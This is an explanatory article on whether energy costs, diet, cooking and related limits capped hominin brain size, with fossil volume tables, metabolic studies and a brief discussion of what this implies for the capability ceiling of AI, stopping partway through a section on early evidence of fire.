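# Did energy, birth and childhood cap human brain size, and do those limits apply to AI?

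## What would it mean for human brain size to have been capped?

The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Most of the difference arose in the last three million years, when the brains of hominins (the human lineage after it split from that of chimpanzees) roughly tripled in volume. The growth then slowed or stopped. Biologists have proposed several limits to explain why: the energy a brain uses, the width of the birth canal, the length of childhood, the heat that brain tissue gives off, and the speed at which nerve cells can signal. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people also cite these limits to argue that biology stopped human intelligence from increasing while more of it would still have been useful. Whether that is true depends on why brain growth slowed or stopped.

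### How much the brain grew

Skulls outlast brains, so researchers estimate brain size from endocranial volume, the volume inside the skull. They measure it in cubic centimetres from a cast of the cavity or a CT scan. This volume is slightly larger than the brain because fluid, membranes and blood vessels take up part of the space, as de Sousa, Beaudet and colleagues (2023) note in *From fossils to mind*. The two methods can give different results. One skull from Java measured 870 cubic centimetres by cast and 959 by scan, according to Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023) in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*.

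Their survey gives a mean of 1,330 cubic centimetres for living people and 405 for chimpanzees. *Australopithecus afarensis*, an upright-walking African hominin of about 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago, averages 446 based on four skulls, about a tenth more than a chimpanzee. De Sousa and colleagues put *Australopithecus* as a whole some 20% above chimpanzees, but the two overlap on either figure. *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers* gives a range of 391 to 568 for adults of the related species *Australopithecus africanus*, and 307 to 461 for chimpanzees. Hominins walked upright for a long time before their brains became much larger than an ape's.

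*The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* (2026) uses a slightly different set of skulls and pairs them with estimates of body mass. The table gives its averages for eight of the species it covers.

| Species | Average age of fossils (million years) | Endocranial volume (cm³) | Number of volume estimates | Body mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.2 | 457 | 4 | 44 |
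| *Homo habilis* | 1.8 | 609 | 6 | 37 |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.0 | 949 | 29 | 62 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 0.3 | 1,282 | 9 | 61 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | 0.08 | 1,410 | 21 | 88 |
| *Homo sapiens* (fossil) | 0.04 | 1,469 | 71 | 65 |
| *Homo naledi* | 0.27 | 545 | 3 | 42 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 0.39 | 417 | 1 | 30 |

Bodies grew too, but not nearly enough to account for the increase in brain size. Between *A. afarensis* and fossil *H. sapiens*, body mass rose by about half while brain volume more than tripled. Across other living primates, a species with twice the body mass has on average a brain about 1.7 times as large. Within the genus *Homo*, the brain is about 2.4 times as large, though that estimate is based on only seven species.

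Hominin brain size has not risen steadily. *H. naledi* and *H. floresiensis*, in the last two rows of the table, lived within the last few hundred thousand years with brains not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. Living people also have smaller brains than their recent ancestors. Tattersall and colleagues give a mean of 1,499 cubic centimetres for *H. sapiens* of the late Ice Age, so the average has since fallen by about 11%. Researchers disagree about the pace of the earlier rise. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) found two periods of growth with a long standstill between them, whereas *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) found gradual growth within species that was faster in the later ones.

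### What the brain uses

An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, or 2% of the mass of a 70-kilogram body. *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy demands, reports that the body at rest uses an average of about 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute, of which the brain uses 49, or about 20%. The body releases roughly 20 kilojoules of energy for each litre of oxygen it uses to burn fuel, so the brain runs on 16 or 17 watts, usually rounded to 20.

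The 20% is a share of resting energy, so the brain uses a smaller share of the total energy an active person burns in a day. Estimates vary somewhat, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives 19 to 24% for adult humans, compared with 9 to 13% for chimpanzees.

Demanding mental tasks use only about 5% more energy than rest, according to a review of brain-scanning studies by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, which Quanta Magazine reported in *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025). A brain therefore uses nearly as much energy at rest as it does during hard thinking, so an animal with a larger brain needs more energy all the time.

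### How selection sets the size of an organ

Brain size varies within a population, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in this trait. If individuals with slightly larger brains have higher fitness, meaning they leave more surviving offspring, the average brain size rises from one generation to the next. The rise can be very slow. Over the three million years from *Australopithecus* to living people, brains grew by an average of about 30 cubic centimetres, or two tablespoons, every hundred thousand years. The average stops rising when individuals slightly above it no longer leave more surviving offspring than those slightly below it.

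Every part of a body draws on the same limited supply of energy and material, so a larger organ leaves less for the others. *Revisiting Nature's "Unifying Patterns"* gives the example of male howler monkeys. Those with larger vocal organs roar louder, which attracts mates and intimidates rivals, but they also have smaller testes and produce less sperm. *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022) argues that a larger brain likewise evolves only where it adds more to survival and reproduction than it takes away through its energy use and the slower development that comes with it. The same mental improvement can therefore enlarge the brain in one lineage and not in another. In fast-flying bats, for which a large brain is exceptionally burdensome, brains may even have shrunk.

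Experiments on guppies provide some evidence of both benefits and costs of larger brains. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) describes breeding guppies for larger and smaller brains, then giving them a learning task. Large-brained females did better, although Healy and Rowe disputed that this showed better learning. Heldstab and colleagues cite work linking larger brains in guppies to smaller guts and weaker immune responses. These experiments support a trade-off in guppies, but they can't show at what brain size the costs and benefits balanced in hominins.

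All of this assumes that selection acted on brain size itself, and it may not have. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) discusses a mathematical model in which human-sized brains arise as a by-product of selection on fertility. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (Hubbe and Harvati, 2026) compared the measurements of 87 skulls with six models of evolutionary change and found little support for steady selection toward larger braincases. Models of random drift and long-run stability mostly fitted better. If brain size increased as a side effect of something else, that other cause may also explain why the increase ended.

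### Three ways for growth to stop

Human brains may have stopped evolving to be larger because they reached a hard limit, a size beyond which growth is impossible or fatal, whatever the benefit. An example would be the largest head that could fit through the birth canal, at least before caesarean sections.

Human brain size may instead have reached an optimum set by trade-offs, the size at which a slightly larger brain would reduce fitness as much as it increased it. A larger brain would still work and even be useful, but people who had one would leave fewer offspring, because needing more food or more years to grow up would reduce their reproduction more than the extra ability would increase it.

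The remaining possibility is that a slightly larger brain would no longer increase fitness, even if it had no drawbacks.

Packing for a flight works the same way. Suppose three travellers each check in a 23-kilogram suitcase. The first is flying with an airline that refuses anything heavier. The second pays by the kilogram and stopped packing when the next sweater wasn't worth the fee. The third has already packed everything she could wear. Nobody could tell from the weight alone why each traveller stopped. The difference would appear only if the terms changed. Without the limit or the fee, the first two would pack more, while the third would still check in 23 kilograms.

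Saying that human brain size was capped means that a limit or a drawback stopped the growth while larger brains would still have been useful. Diminishing returns, where each further unit of brain adds less than the one before, are not evidence against this claim, because they don't show that the benefits had run out. A traveller who pays for luggage by the kilogram packs her most useful clothes first, so each later item is worth less to her, but she stops because of the fee. Larger brains could likewise keep bringing small benefits well past the point where the drawbacks outweigh them.

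Human bodies can evidently carry and feed a brain well above today's average size, so that average is not itself a hard limit. Ice Age *H. sapiens* had brains about 170 cubic centimetres larger on average than people have now, and *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) gives a range of 1,100 to 1,800 grams for brain mass in modern humans. This does not rule out a hard limit, because a fatal one can keep the average some distance below it. Brain size varies, so if the average rose, more individuals would exceed the limit.

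### Size, intelligence and offspring

A cap on brain size need not be a cap on intelligence, because the two are only loosely connected across species. Mahon's review gives brain masses of up to 9,200 grams for the sperm whale and 6,000 grams for elephants, several times the human figure. Gorillas and oxen both have brains of about 500 grams but behave very differently, and crows and their relatives show sophisticated behaviour with brains of 6 to 15 grams. Brain size as a share of body mass is not a reliable measure of intelligence either, since the brain makes up about 2% of a human's body mass but as much as 10% of a shrew's.

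Within the hominin lineage, where the basic plan of the brain stayed much the same, size is a better clue to intelligence. Stone tools and other remains grow more elaborate over roughly the period in which brains grew. But researchers have also found stone tools and signs of butchery alongside the fossils of *H. floresiensis*, whose brain measured 417 cubic centimetres. Tattersall and colleagues argue that the recent shrinkage of human brains happened because thinking improved. On their account, once people began to reason with symbols and language, they needed less brain tissue to get better results, and the surplus became a burden. They infer this from the order of events, since nobody can test the reasoning of someone who died 100,000 years ago, but it would explain how intelligence could rise while brain volume fell.

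Limited energy can also affect how a brain runs, whatever its size. Quanta Magazine reports that neurons fire about four times a second on average, although they would transmit the most information at around 250 times a second. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey attributes this to evolution favouring information per unit of energy over total information. If he is right, limited energy may have restricted the performance of brain tissue as well as its amount.

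There are two separate steps between a larger brain and more descendants. The cognitive return is the gain in thinking ability from a larger or better brain. The fitness return is the gain in surviving offspring from greater thinking ability. A forager who can remember where forty more fruit trees stand has gained a cognitive return. If those trees bear fruit in the hungry months, one more of her children may live, which is a fitness return. If food is already plentiful and most child deaths are from disease, her better memory has no effect that selection can act on. Similarly, a talent for algebra would presumably not have helped an Ice Age hunter raise more surviving children.

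Heldstab and colleagues make a similar point about animals in general. Mental abilities that do not help an animal meet its energy needs can spread only if they improve survival or reproduction enough to make up for the energy used by the brain tissue they require. They note that group-living lemurs face social problems much like those of monkeys, yet have clearly smaller brains. Having a use for intelligence was therefore not enough by itself to enlarge the lemurs' brains.

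The phrase "the benefits have run out" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that extra brain tissue stopped improving thinking ability, or that extra thinking ability stopped increasing the number of offspring. In the second case, a more intelligent hominin was possible but would have had no more children than its neighbours.

The reason the hominin brain stopped growing matters for AI. An artificial neural network, a program built from many simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells, does not have to fit through a birth canal or be fed by a nursing mother. If constraints peculiar to bodies stopped the brain from growing, the human level of intelligence is poor evidence about how capable a mind without those constraints could be. It is equally poor evidence if greater intelligence had merely stopped leading to more offspring, since computers are not built to reproduce. If larger brains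 had stopped improving cognition, that would be stronger evidence of a ceiling for AI, but only if the cause lay in the problems that minds have to solve and not in the properties of neurons. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles make the comparison with AI themselves, noting that adding parameters, the adjustable numbers that play the part of synapses, has been key to better performance in networks of a given design. Even a firm finding that bodily constraints stopped the brain from growing would only remove one reason to expect a ceiling near the human level. It would not show how far above that level a machine could go, and machines have their own constraints, in chips and electricity.

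## What does a large brain cost to run, and how was the energy found?

The human brain runs on 16 or 17 watts, and it uses most of that to send signals and stay ready to send them. Pumps in the outer membrane of a neuron, or nerve cell, push charged sodium atoms out and pull charged potassium atoms in, which leaves a small voltage across the membrane. When the neuron fires, channels open and let the charged atoms flow back, and the pumps then have to restore the difference. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the sending cell releases a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell, which then requires more pumping. According to Heldstab and colleagues, this transmission at synapses uses more energy than any other part of signalling. Charged atoms also leak through the membrane between signals, so the pumps never stop. This is partly why a brain at rest uses nearly as much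 energy as one at work.

How much more energy a larger brain uses depends on which part of it grows. The cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, contains about 80% of the brain's neurons but uses only about 10% of its energy, according to de Sousa and colleagues. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, contains about 20% of the neurons and uses nearly 60% of the energy. Human cortex may use unusually little energy for a mammal's. In nine other mammal species, a given volume of cortex has about the same number of ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms flow. Human neurons have far fewer than expected from this pattern, according to MIT News, which may reduce the energy needed to pump those atoms.

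Unlike a muscle, a brain cannot cut its energy use when food is short, and even a temporary break in its fuel supply can damage it. Heldstab and colleagues explain that body fat is only a partial reserve, because ketones made from fat can meet just 60 to 70% of the brain's needs. An animal therefore has to feed its brain through the worst weeks of the year, however good its average food supply is. Heldstab and colleagues cite a comparison of 1,104 mammal species in which hibernators had smaller brains for their body size than species that stay active all year. Brains also shrank in Bornean orangutans, which live through long fruit shortages, and in extinct dwarf hippos that could not leave their small islands when food ran out.

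### The costlier parts of the cortex

The brain regions that grew most in human evolution seem to use a relatively large amount of energy. Castrillon, Epp and colleagues (2023), in *An energy costly architecture of neuromodulators for human brain evolution and cognition*, scanned 30 people to measure simultaneously how much glucose each part of the cortex burns and how closely its activity rises and falls with activity elsewhere. They took the second measurement as a sign of how much signalling a region does. Well-connected regions burned more glucose. But networks in the frontal and parietal lobes, which take part in planning, attention and memory, burned more than expected from their connections, while networks for the senses and movement burned less. The difference was up to 67%.

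The "up to 67%" figure seems to compare the extremes, since glucose use strayed from the prediction by at most about 25% of the average in either direction, and 1.25 divided by 0.75 is 1.67. The typical gap between the two kinds of network must be smaller. The figure also describes energy use for a given amount of connectivity, which is not quite the same as energy use per gram.

Castrillon and colleagues attribute the extra energy use to neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine, which adjust how readily whole circuits respond. Neuromodulators act through a slow series of chemical steps that each use energy.

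According to an article in The Conversation, the brain's energy use rose at an accelerating rate during human evolution because the regions that use the most energy expanded fastest. The evidence is rather weak. Across 335 regions, the correlation between a region's energy use and its expansion since the split from chimpanzees was 0.30, so differences in expansion account for about 9% of the variation in energy use. The result was barely statistically significant, and it narrowly missed significance once the researchers removed outliers.

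The whole human brain burns about as much glucose as expected for a mammal brain of its size. In the ten species that Castrillon and colleagues compared, larger brains used slightly less glucose per gram, so doubling brain volume multiplied total use by about 1.8. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* reports a steeper relationship for primates, in which energy use rises in proportion to brain size because it follows the number of neurons. Neither relationship is steep enough to explain by itself why brain size stopped increasing.

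### Trading gut for brain

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis to explain how hominins fed a larger brain. Aiello sets out the argument in *Brains and guts in human evolution*. An average mammal of human size would have a brain that uses about 3 watts, and the human brain uses nearly five times that. Yet according to the data Aiello and Wheeler had, the human basal metabolic rate, the energy a body uses at complete rest, was no higher than that of an average mammal of the same mass. If so, some other part of the body had to be using less.

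The table gives Aiello's figures for a 65-kilogram man whose body uses 90.6 watts at rest. In these figures, the brain uses 16% of that power, somewhat below the usual estimate of 20%.

| Tissue | Mass (kg) | Watts per kilogram | Total watts | Share of basal metabolic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1.3 | 11.2 | 14.6 | 16% |
| Heart | 0.3 | 32.3 | 9.7 | 11% |
| Kidneys | 0.3 | 23.3 | 7.0 | 8% |
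| Liver | 1.4 | 12.2 | 17.1 | 19% |
| Gut | 1.1 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 15% |
| Skeletal muscle | 27.0 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 15% |

The brain, heart, kidneys, liver and gut make up about 7% of the body's mass and use 68% of its resting energy. Aiello and Wheeler compared the mass of each of these organs in humans with the mass expected in a 65-kilogram primate. Together the five organs weighed 4.40 kilograms, almost exactly the expected 4.45. But the brain was 850 grams heavier than expected and the gut was 781 grams lighter, about 60% of its expected mass. Because gut uses slightly more energy per kilogram than brain, the additional brain uses about 9.5 watts, roughly what the missing gut would have used.

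Aiello also explains why the saving could hardly have come from anywhere else. The heart has to be large enough to pump blood around the body, and the kidneys large enough to concentrate urine. The liver stores the glucose that the brain burns, so it can't shrink as the brain grows. Muscle uses so little energy at rest that, to make the same saving, a man would have to replace 19 kilograms of it, 70% of the total, with tissue that used none.

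Gut size can vary more because it depends on diet. Leaves and other fibrous foods need long fermentation in a large gut, while fruit, oily seeds and meat do not. On this account, a better diet removed an obstacle to larger brains, but something else made them useful.

Other primates seemed to fit. Across 18 species, those with larger guts tended to have smaller brains, both relative to body size (correlation -0.69). The lar gibbon eats more fruit than its relative the siamang, and has a smaller gut and a larger brain. Guts do not fossilise, but Aiello infers that an early *Homo erectus* from Nariokotome in Kenya had a smaller gut than the australopithecines before it, because its skeleton has a narrower abdominal region.

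### A hundred mammals

The largest test of the hypothesis produced evidence against it. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, collected brain sizes and organ masses for 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates. They compared animals by fat-free body mass because body fat would make an animal's organs seem small for its weight. Species with relatively large brains did not have smaller guts, livers, hearts or kidneys.

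Mammals with larger brains tended to have less fat. Navarrete and colleagues interpret fat and brains as alternative protections against starvation, since a fat animal can live on its reserves through a lean season and a clever one can look for other food. Having both is difficult for most mammals because fat is heavy to carry, particularly when running from a predator. Humans have both, and the proposed reason is that walking on two legs uses so little energy that the extra weight matters less.

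Not everyone thought this settled the human case. Jack Baker, a researcher at the University of New Mexico, told Live Science that the expensive-tissue hypothesis is specifically about human origins, and that the primates in the sample showed no trade-off between brain and fat either. Aiello called the data a significant improvement on what she and Wheeler had used.

The objection has some force. Across 100 species, mammals with larger brains don't appear to have smaller guts in general, but a single lineage could still have evolved a smaller gut that freed energy for a larger brain, after a change of diet that few other mammals made. In *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, Isler and van Schaik, who had both worked on the 2011 test, rejected the hypothesis as a general principle but thought it might still explain the difference between humans and great apes. To check, researchers would need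 detailed measurements of great ape organs, which were not available.

Results from other animals are mixed. Besides the guppies with smaller guts, Heldstab and colleagues list support for a trade-off between brain and gut in cichlid fish, frogs and toads, but little or none in birds, bats or primates. Comparisons among living people have not helped much so far either. Shirley Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition*, scanned 70 young women of South Asian ancestry to see whether larger brains went with less muscle and smaller organs. The estimate was in that direction, but its margin of error included no effect and the opposite effect. They also had to leave out the gut, because it moves too much during a scan.

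The small human gut still needs an explanation, and it probably did save energy. But there is now less support for the idea that the gut had to shrink, gram for gram, before the brain could grow. That idea depended on the human body as a whole using no more energy than expected.

### More income or less spending

In Isler and van Schaik's expensive brain framework, an animal whose brain is larger than its ancestors' must take in more energy, use less on something else, or do both. A smaller gut is one of many ways to use less energy. An animal can also use less on movement, growth or reproduction.

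Some species seem to have larger brains because they take in more energy. Placental mammals with a high basal metabolic rate for their body mass also tend to have relatively large brains, contrary to what Aiello and Wheeler believed. In an analysis using measurements of more than 7,000 skulls, differences in metabolic rate accounted for up to 35% of the variation in relative brain size among primates. Isler and van Schaik caution that although better food can support a larger brain, a larger brain can also help an animal find better food. Comparing living species can't separate these effects.

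Birds provide examples of saving energy elsewhere to support a larger brain. In 194 species, those with heavier flight muscles had smaller brains once the researchers had allowed for body mass. Heldstab and colleagues report that migratory birds have smaller brains than birds that don't migrate, and that brain size decreases with the distance traveled. Animals with larger brains also tend to grow more slowly and to have young later and less often, which saves energy but reduces the number of offspring.

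The framework also helps explain why so few animals have taken either route. A species that digests tough leaves may be unable to increase its intake reliably. A very small animal may gain little from intelligence because predators will probably eat it anyway.

### Measuring what people use

To find out which route hominins took, researchers needed to know the total energy expenditure of people and apes, which is the energy a body uses in a day, including activity. For a long time they estimated it by adding the energy used in each activity to the basal metabolic rate. Aiello (2025) explains in *The Homo erectus Female Revisited* that the doubly labelled water method replaced most of that guesswork.

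The person or animal drinks water that contains rare but harmless heavy isotopes of hydrogen and oxygen. The heavy hydrogen leaves the body only in water, such as urine and sweat, while the heavy oxygen also leaves in exhaled carbon dioxide. Researchers sample urine or saliva over the following days to measure how much faster the oxygen disappears than the hydrogen. From the difference, they calculate how much carbon dioxide the body produced, and from that how much fuel it burned. The subject can go about normal life during the measurement, which makes the method useful for studying animals such as gorillas.

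In 2016 Pontzer, Brown and colleagues compared the daily energy use of humans and all the other great apes in *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history*. After they adjusted for body size and physical activity, humans used about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. Much of the difference was in basal metabolic rate, so human organs were using more energy even at rest. Humans also had the most body fat.

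These amounts are large compared with the energy the brain uses. A human has roughly 900 grams more brain than a chimpanzee. At Aiello's figure of 11.2 watts per kilogram, this extra tissue uses a little over 200 kilocalories a day, or about half the difference in total energy expenditure. So hominins would not have needed a smaller gut to power a larger brain, and they had energy left over for other things. Aiello now accepts that humans have the highest total energy expenditure for their size among the apes.

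An animal with a higher resting metabolic rate doesn't necessarily use more energy overall, though, because it can compensate by moving less. Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues (2024) looked for such compensation in *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans' unique metabolism*. They divided the energy each group uses by the energy expected for a mammal of the same size and body composition at the same temperature, so a value of 1.5 means 50% more energy than expected. They included temperature because mammals in cold places use more energy to stay warm, and most primates live in the tropics. An earlier analysis that ignored temperature had found that primates use only half as much energy as other mammals.

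| Group | Resting | Active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 1.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Chimpanzees | 1.48 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Hadza hunter-gatherers, Tanzania | 1.64 | 1.24 | 1.42 |

Chimpanzees use far more energy at rest than a typical mammal and far less on activity, so their total is ordinary. The Hadza are high on both, and their total after the adjustments is nearly 50% higher than a chimpanzee's. Americans in the same study used about 30% less energy on activity than the Hadza, but their total, at 1.20, was still well above the mammal average.

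Yegian and colleagues suggest that sweating made this possible. Nearly all the energy a body uses ends up as heat, so a body whose organs use more energy must either lose heat faster or rest more. Humans sweat heavily and have little fur to trap the heat, so they can support organs that use a lot of energy and still walk long distances in a hot climate.

Some figures in the table are uncertain. The chimpanzees lived in zoos and sanctuaries, where they had little reason to travel, though Yegian and colleagues calculated that 50% more activity would raise the active figure only to 0.74, which still leaves a large gap. The resting figure for the Hadza was estimated from body mass, not measured. Active energy is the total minus resting energy, so an error in the resting figure would shift the active figure in the opposite direction. The Hadza total, which shows whether the energy budget grew,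 avoids this problem because it was measured with doubly labelled water.

### Was the budget fixed?

Researchers still disagree about whether a person's daily energy budget can increase. Pontzer has argued that it is constrained, so people who exercise more use less energy on other processes in the body. One of the main pieces of evidence was that 30 Hadza adults used about as much energy for their fat-free mass as 239 Americans, although the Hadza were around ten times more active. Yegian's 2024 analysis compared the same Hadza measurements with a different American sample, using a different correction for body size, and found that the Americans' adjusted energy use was 14% lower.

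Newer studies have not settled the argument. In *Longitudinal and cross-sectional evidence that daily resting and activity energy expenditures are independent*, Yegian, Pachus and colleagues (2026) asked 12 adults to be active for ten days and avoid activity for another ten. During the active period, the adults used about 250 kilocalories a day more on activity and 272 more in total, with no drop in resting energy use. A sample of 268 other adults showed no sign of a trade-off either. But Pontzer and Trexler's 2026 analysis of exercise trials found that the body offset about 30% of the added energy. Yegian and colleagues object that some participants in those trials may have moved less during the rest of the day. Their own experiment was small and short, and Pontzer has suggested that the body may take longer to adjust.

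This disagreement matters less for human evolution than it may seem to, because a species' energy budget can evolve even if each person's body keeps within narrow limits. Aiello describes the constrained model as a range that selection has set for each species, and related ape species have ended up with quite different ranges. On either view, the human lineage raised its energy use well above that of a chimpanzee. Fossils do not preserve metabolic rates, so nobody knows exactly when this increase happened, or whether it came before the larger brain or along with it.

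The energy for a large brain probably came from a different way of getting food. Kraft and colleagues studied how much energy present-day foragers gain and use. Aiello reports that they argue cooperative hunting and gathering brings in more calories per hour than an ape's way of feeding, and that this mattered more than savings such as a smaller gut or more efficient walking. Cooking may have added to the gain.

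If hominins could enlarge their energy budget, then energy did not impose a hard limit at any brain size they reached. A larger brain used more energy, which a larger budget could supply. A slightly larger brain also needs little extra energy. Another 100 cubic centimetres would use a little over 1 watt, or about 23 kilocalories a day, which is a quarter of the energy in a banana. The larger brains of Ice Age *Homo sapiens* would have used about 40 kilocalories a day more than the average brain does now, if their tissue burned energy at the same rate.

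Even a quarter of a banana a day can matter to natural selection, because that energy might otherwise go towards another child. Aiello estimates that pregnancy and breastfeeding required about 304 kilocalories a day from a *Homo erectus* mother, averaged over the roughly three years from one birth to the next. If she had to feed an additional 100 cubic centimetres of her own brain entirely out of that amount, each pregnancy and period of breastfeeding would take about three months longer, and she would have about one child fewer in every thirteen. If the larger brain helped her find 23 more kilocalories a day, that would cancel the loss, and 50 more would leave her better off than before.

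Energy could therefore have capped the human brain only through a trade-off, at the size where the benefit of a slightly larger brain no longer justified the extra energy it used. That size depended on how much food a slightly better brain could bring in during a bad season, and it would have changed whenever food became easier to get. More energy did not guarantee a larger brain, because calories used for body fat or reproduction were not available to the brain. Humans also have at least three times as much body fat as chimpanzees and half the time between births.

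## Did cooking or a richer diet lift a limit on brain size?

Wild chimpanzees feed for about 6.8 hours a day, orangutans for 7.2 and gorillas for 7.8, and they also need time to travel, rest and build nests. A larger brain needs more food, and food takes time to find and chew, so the length of the day could limit brain size. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, calculated that limit for a primate that eats only raw food. They concluded that *Homo erectus* and later hominins had exceeded it, probably by cooking.

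### How long it takes to feed a brain

The model starts with the energy a neuron uses. Herculano-Houzel compared six species of rodents and primates in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*. The number of neurons varied about 1,200-fold between mouse and human, but the glucose used per neuron varied by only about 40%. Neurons in the cortex use far more energy than those in the cerebellum, but the proportions of the two are fairly constant across mammals, so the model can use a whole-brain average of about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons.

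For the rest of the body, the model uses Kleiber's law, a long-established rule for mammals. A body of *M* kilograms needs about 70 × *M*^0.75 kilocalories a day at rest. The food a primate gathers in an hour also rises with its size. Across 11 species, from marmosets to gorillas, Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel estimated it at 25.35 × *M*^0.526 kilocalories. The feeding time for an animal with *N* billion neurons is its total energy need divided by its hourly intake:

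hours per day = (70 × *M*^0.75 + 6 × *N*) ÷ (25.35 × *M*^0.526)

The table works this out for a gorilla and for a primate with the body and brain of a human.

| | Gorilla | Human-sized primate |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass (kg) | 124.7 | 70 |
| Neurons (billion) | 33.4 | 86 |
| Energy for the body (kcal per day) | 2,612 | 1,694 |
| Energy for the brain (kcal per day) | 200 | 516 |
| Food gathered (kcal per hour) | 321 | 237 |
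| Feeding time (hours per day) | 8.8 | 9.3 |

Gorillas sometimes feed for ten hours a day, but Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel doubt that any ape could sustain much more than eight. When rain interrupts gorillas' feeding, they make up the time by resting less. Orangutans feed for up to eight hours a day and still lose weight when food is scarce.

Body size and brain size trade off in this model because a primate's energy needs grow faster with body mass than its food intake does. Doubling body mass multiplies the food gathered per hour by 1.44 and the energy the body needs by 1.68. The next table shows how much energy is left for the brain of a primate that feeds eight hours a day.

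| Body mass (kg) | Food gathered (kcal per day) | Energy for the body (kcal per day) | Neurons it can afford (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 681 | 394 | 48 |
| 24 | 1,079 | 759 | 53 |
| 50 | 1,588 | 1,316 | 45 |
| 70 | 1,895 | 1,694 | 34 |
| 100 | 2,286 | 2,214 | 12 |

Above 24 kilograms, each increase in body size reduces the number of neurons the animal can supply with energy. This would explain why the largest apes have small brains for their size. A gorilla would need another 122 billion neurons, and would have to feed for another 2 hours and 12 minutes a day, for its brain to reach 2% of its body mass, as in humans.

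Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel also applied the model to extinct hominins. *Australopithecus afarensis* and *Homo habilis* would have needed 7.3 to 7.5 hours of feeding a day, about as long as living apes. *Homo erectus*, with an estimated 62 billion neurons, would have needed more than eight hours, and Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* more than nine.

These results are less secure than they look because the researchers estimated how much food primates gather in an hour instead of measuring it. They divided each species' estimated energy needs by its feeding time, which assumes that primates feed for about as long as they must. The model's roughly correct feeding hours for chimpanzees and orangutans are therefore not very surprising.

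The model also seems to overstate how much energy the brain uses. The model's figure for the human brain, 516 kilocalories a day, equals 25 watts, about 50% more than the 16 or 17 watts implied by the brain's oxygen use. If the human brain uses 16.5 watts and the gorilla's figure is reduced in proportion, the human-sized primate and the gorilla would both need to feed for about 8.6 hours a day. The human-sized primate would still be near the limit of what apes manage, but no nearer than the gorilla.

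### What cooking adds

The primatologist Richard Wrangham has proposed that cooking freed hominins from this limit. Cooked food is softer and easier to digest, so it takes less chewing and the gut absorbs more of its energy. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel add that cooking would have supplied the energy for extra neurons and also made them useful, by leaving more time for social life and other demanding activities.

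The energy gain from cooking is clearest for plants. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* cites estimates that cooking plant foods makes their starch 14 to 23% more digestible, their protein 12.7% and their fat 3.7%.

Experiments on mice have given conflicting results about the benefit of cooking meat. In *Genetic Evidence of Human Adaptation to a Cooked Diet*, mice ate beef or sweet potato, raw or cooked, for five days. Those with unlimited cooked food ate fewer calories than those with unlimited raw food, yet kept their weight while the others lost some. But Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, fed mice raw or roasted beef for four days and found no such benefit. The mice on roasted beef ate more than those on raw beef for the same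 change in weight, perhaps because fat had dripped out in the oven, as it would have when hominins roasted meat over a fire.

A modest gain in energy from food could have supported a much larger brain. If cooking provided 14 to 23% more energy from everything a human-sized primate ate, its daily feeding time in the model would fall from 9.3 hours to between 7.6 and 8.2, before counting any time saved on chewing. Because the rest of the body uses most of the energy, a small increase in the total can greatly increase what is left for the brain. On an ape's raw diet, a 70-kilogram primate that feeds for eight hours a day can support 34 billion neurons. With 17% more energy per hour of feeding, it could support 86 billion, the number in a human brain.

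### When hominins had fire

Cooking can explain the growth of the brain only if hominins were cooking while it grew. *Homo erectus* appeared about 1.9 million years ago. The table lists some of the main early evidence for fire.

| Site | Age (years) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wonderwerk Cave, South Africa, lower layer | 1.79 to 1.07 million | Burnt bones of small animals deep inside the cave |
| Koobi Fora and Chesowanja, Kenya | About 1.5 million | Burnt sediment or baked clay beside stone tools in the open |
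| Wonderwerk Cave, upper layer | About 1 million | Wood ash with burnt bone, stone and sediment |
| Evron Quarry, Israel | 1.0 to 0.8 million | Traces of fire invisible to the eye |
| Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, Israel | About 780,000 | Heated fish teeth near clusters of burnt flint |
| Barnham, England | About 400,000 | Campfires with pyrite for striking sparks |

The Kenyan sites are hard to interpret because grass fires are common in the African savanna. *The discovery of fire by humans* notes that the baked clay at Chesowanja could have come from a natural fire nearby, even though it lay among stone tools and animal bones.

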